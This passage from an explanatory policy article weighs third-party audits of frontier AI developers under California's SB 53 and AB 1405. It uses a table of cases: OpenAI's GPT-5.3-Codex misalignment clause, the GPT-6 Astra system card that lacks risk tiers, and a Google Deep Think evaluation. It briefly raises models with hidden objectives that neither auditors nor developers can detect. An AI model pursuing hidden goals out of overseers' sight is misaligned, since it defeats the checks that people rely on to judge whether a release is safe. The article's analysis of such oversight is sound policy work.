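| GPT-5.3-Codex and misalignment safeguards | The clause and OpenAI's note about it | How widely OpenAI used the model internally, and why its Safety Advisory Group judged that it lacked autonomy | What the clause means |
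| GPT-6 Astra and the missing risk tiers | A system card without tiers | Whether OpenAI assigned a loss-of-control tier | Whether SB 53 required OpenAI to publish it |
| Google's Deep Think update | A test score and two release dates | Which model Google was running, and when it carried out further evaluations | Whether the improvement was "material" |

An auditor, unlike a watchdog, could also compare a redacted report with the full text, or check the summaries of internal-use risk against records of how employees used the model. The prospect of such checks alone might change practice, because a safety team has a reason to hold a meeting if it expects someone to ask for the minutes.

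The last column of the table contains mostly questions of interpretation, on which an auditor has no more authority than the Midas Project. Two honest auditors could read OpenAI's misalignment clause differently, and only a court could decide between them. Audits also depend on what the company records. If nobody wrote down why a model seemed safe to release, an auditor could report the missing record but might not be able to reconstruct the decision. A yearly audit could come months after a risky release. Unless auditors get access to a model's internals and have methods that work on models of that size, they will face the same limits on detecting hidden objectives as the developer's own staff.

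The public may not learn much from an audit either. AB 1405 specifies what an audit report must contain, but Mondaq doesn't mention any duty to publish it. A company could keep the criticisms private and announce only that the audit took place, although SB 53's ban on misleading statements would limit what it could claim about the result.

Audits against a company's own framework would also repeat the imbalance between Alder and Birch, because the company that committed to less would get the better report. Newsom's proposal for baseline standards would address this by having auditors hold both companies to the same minimum.
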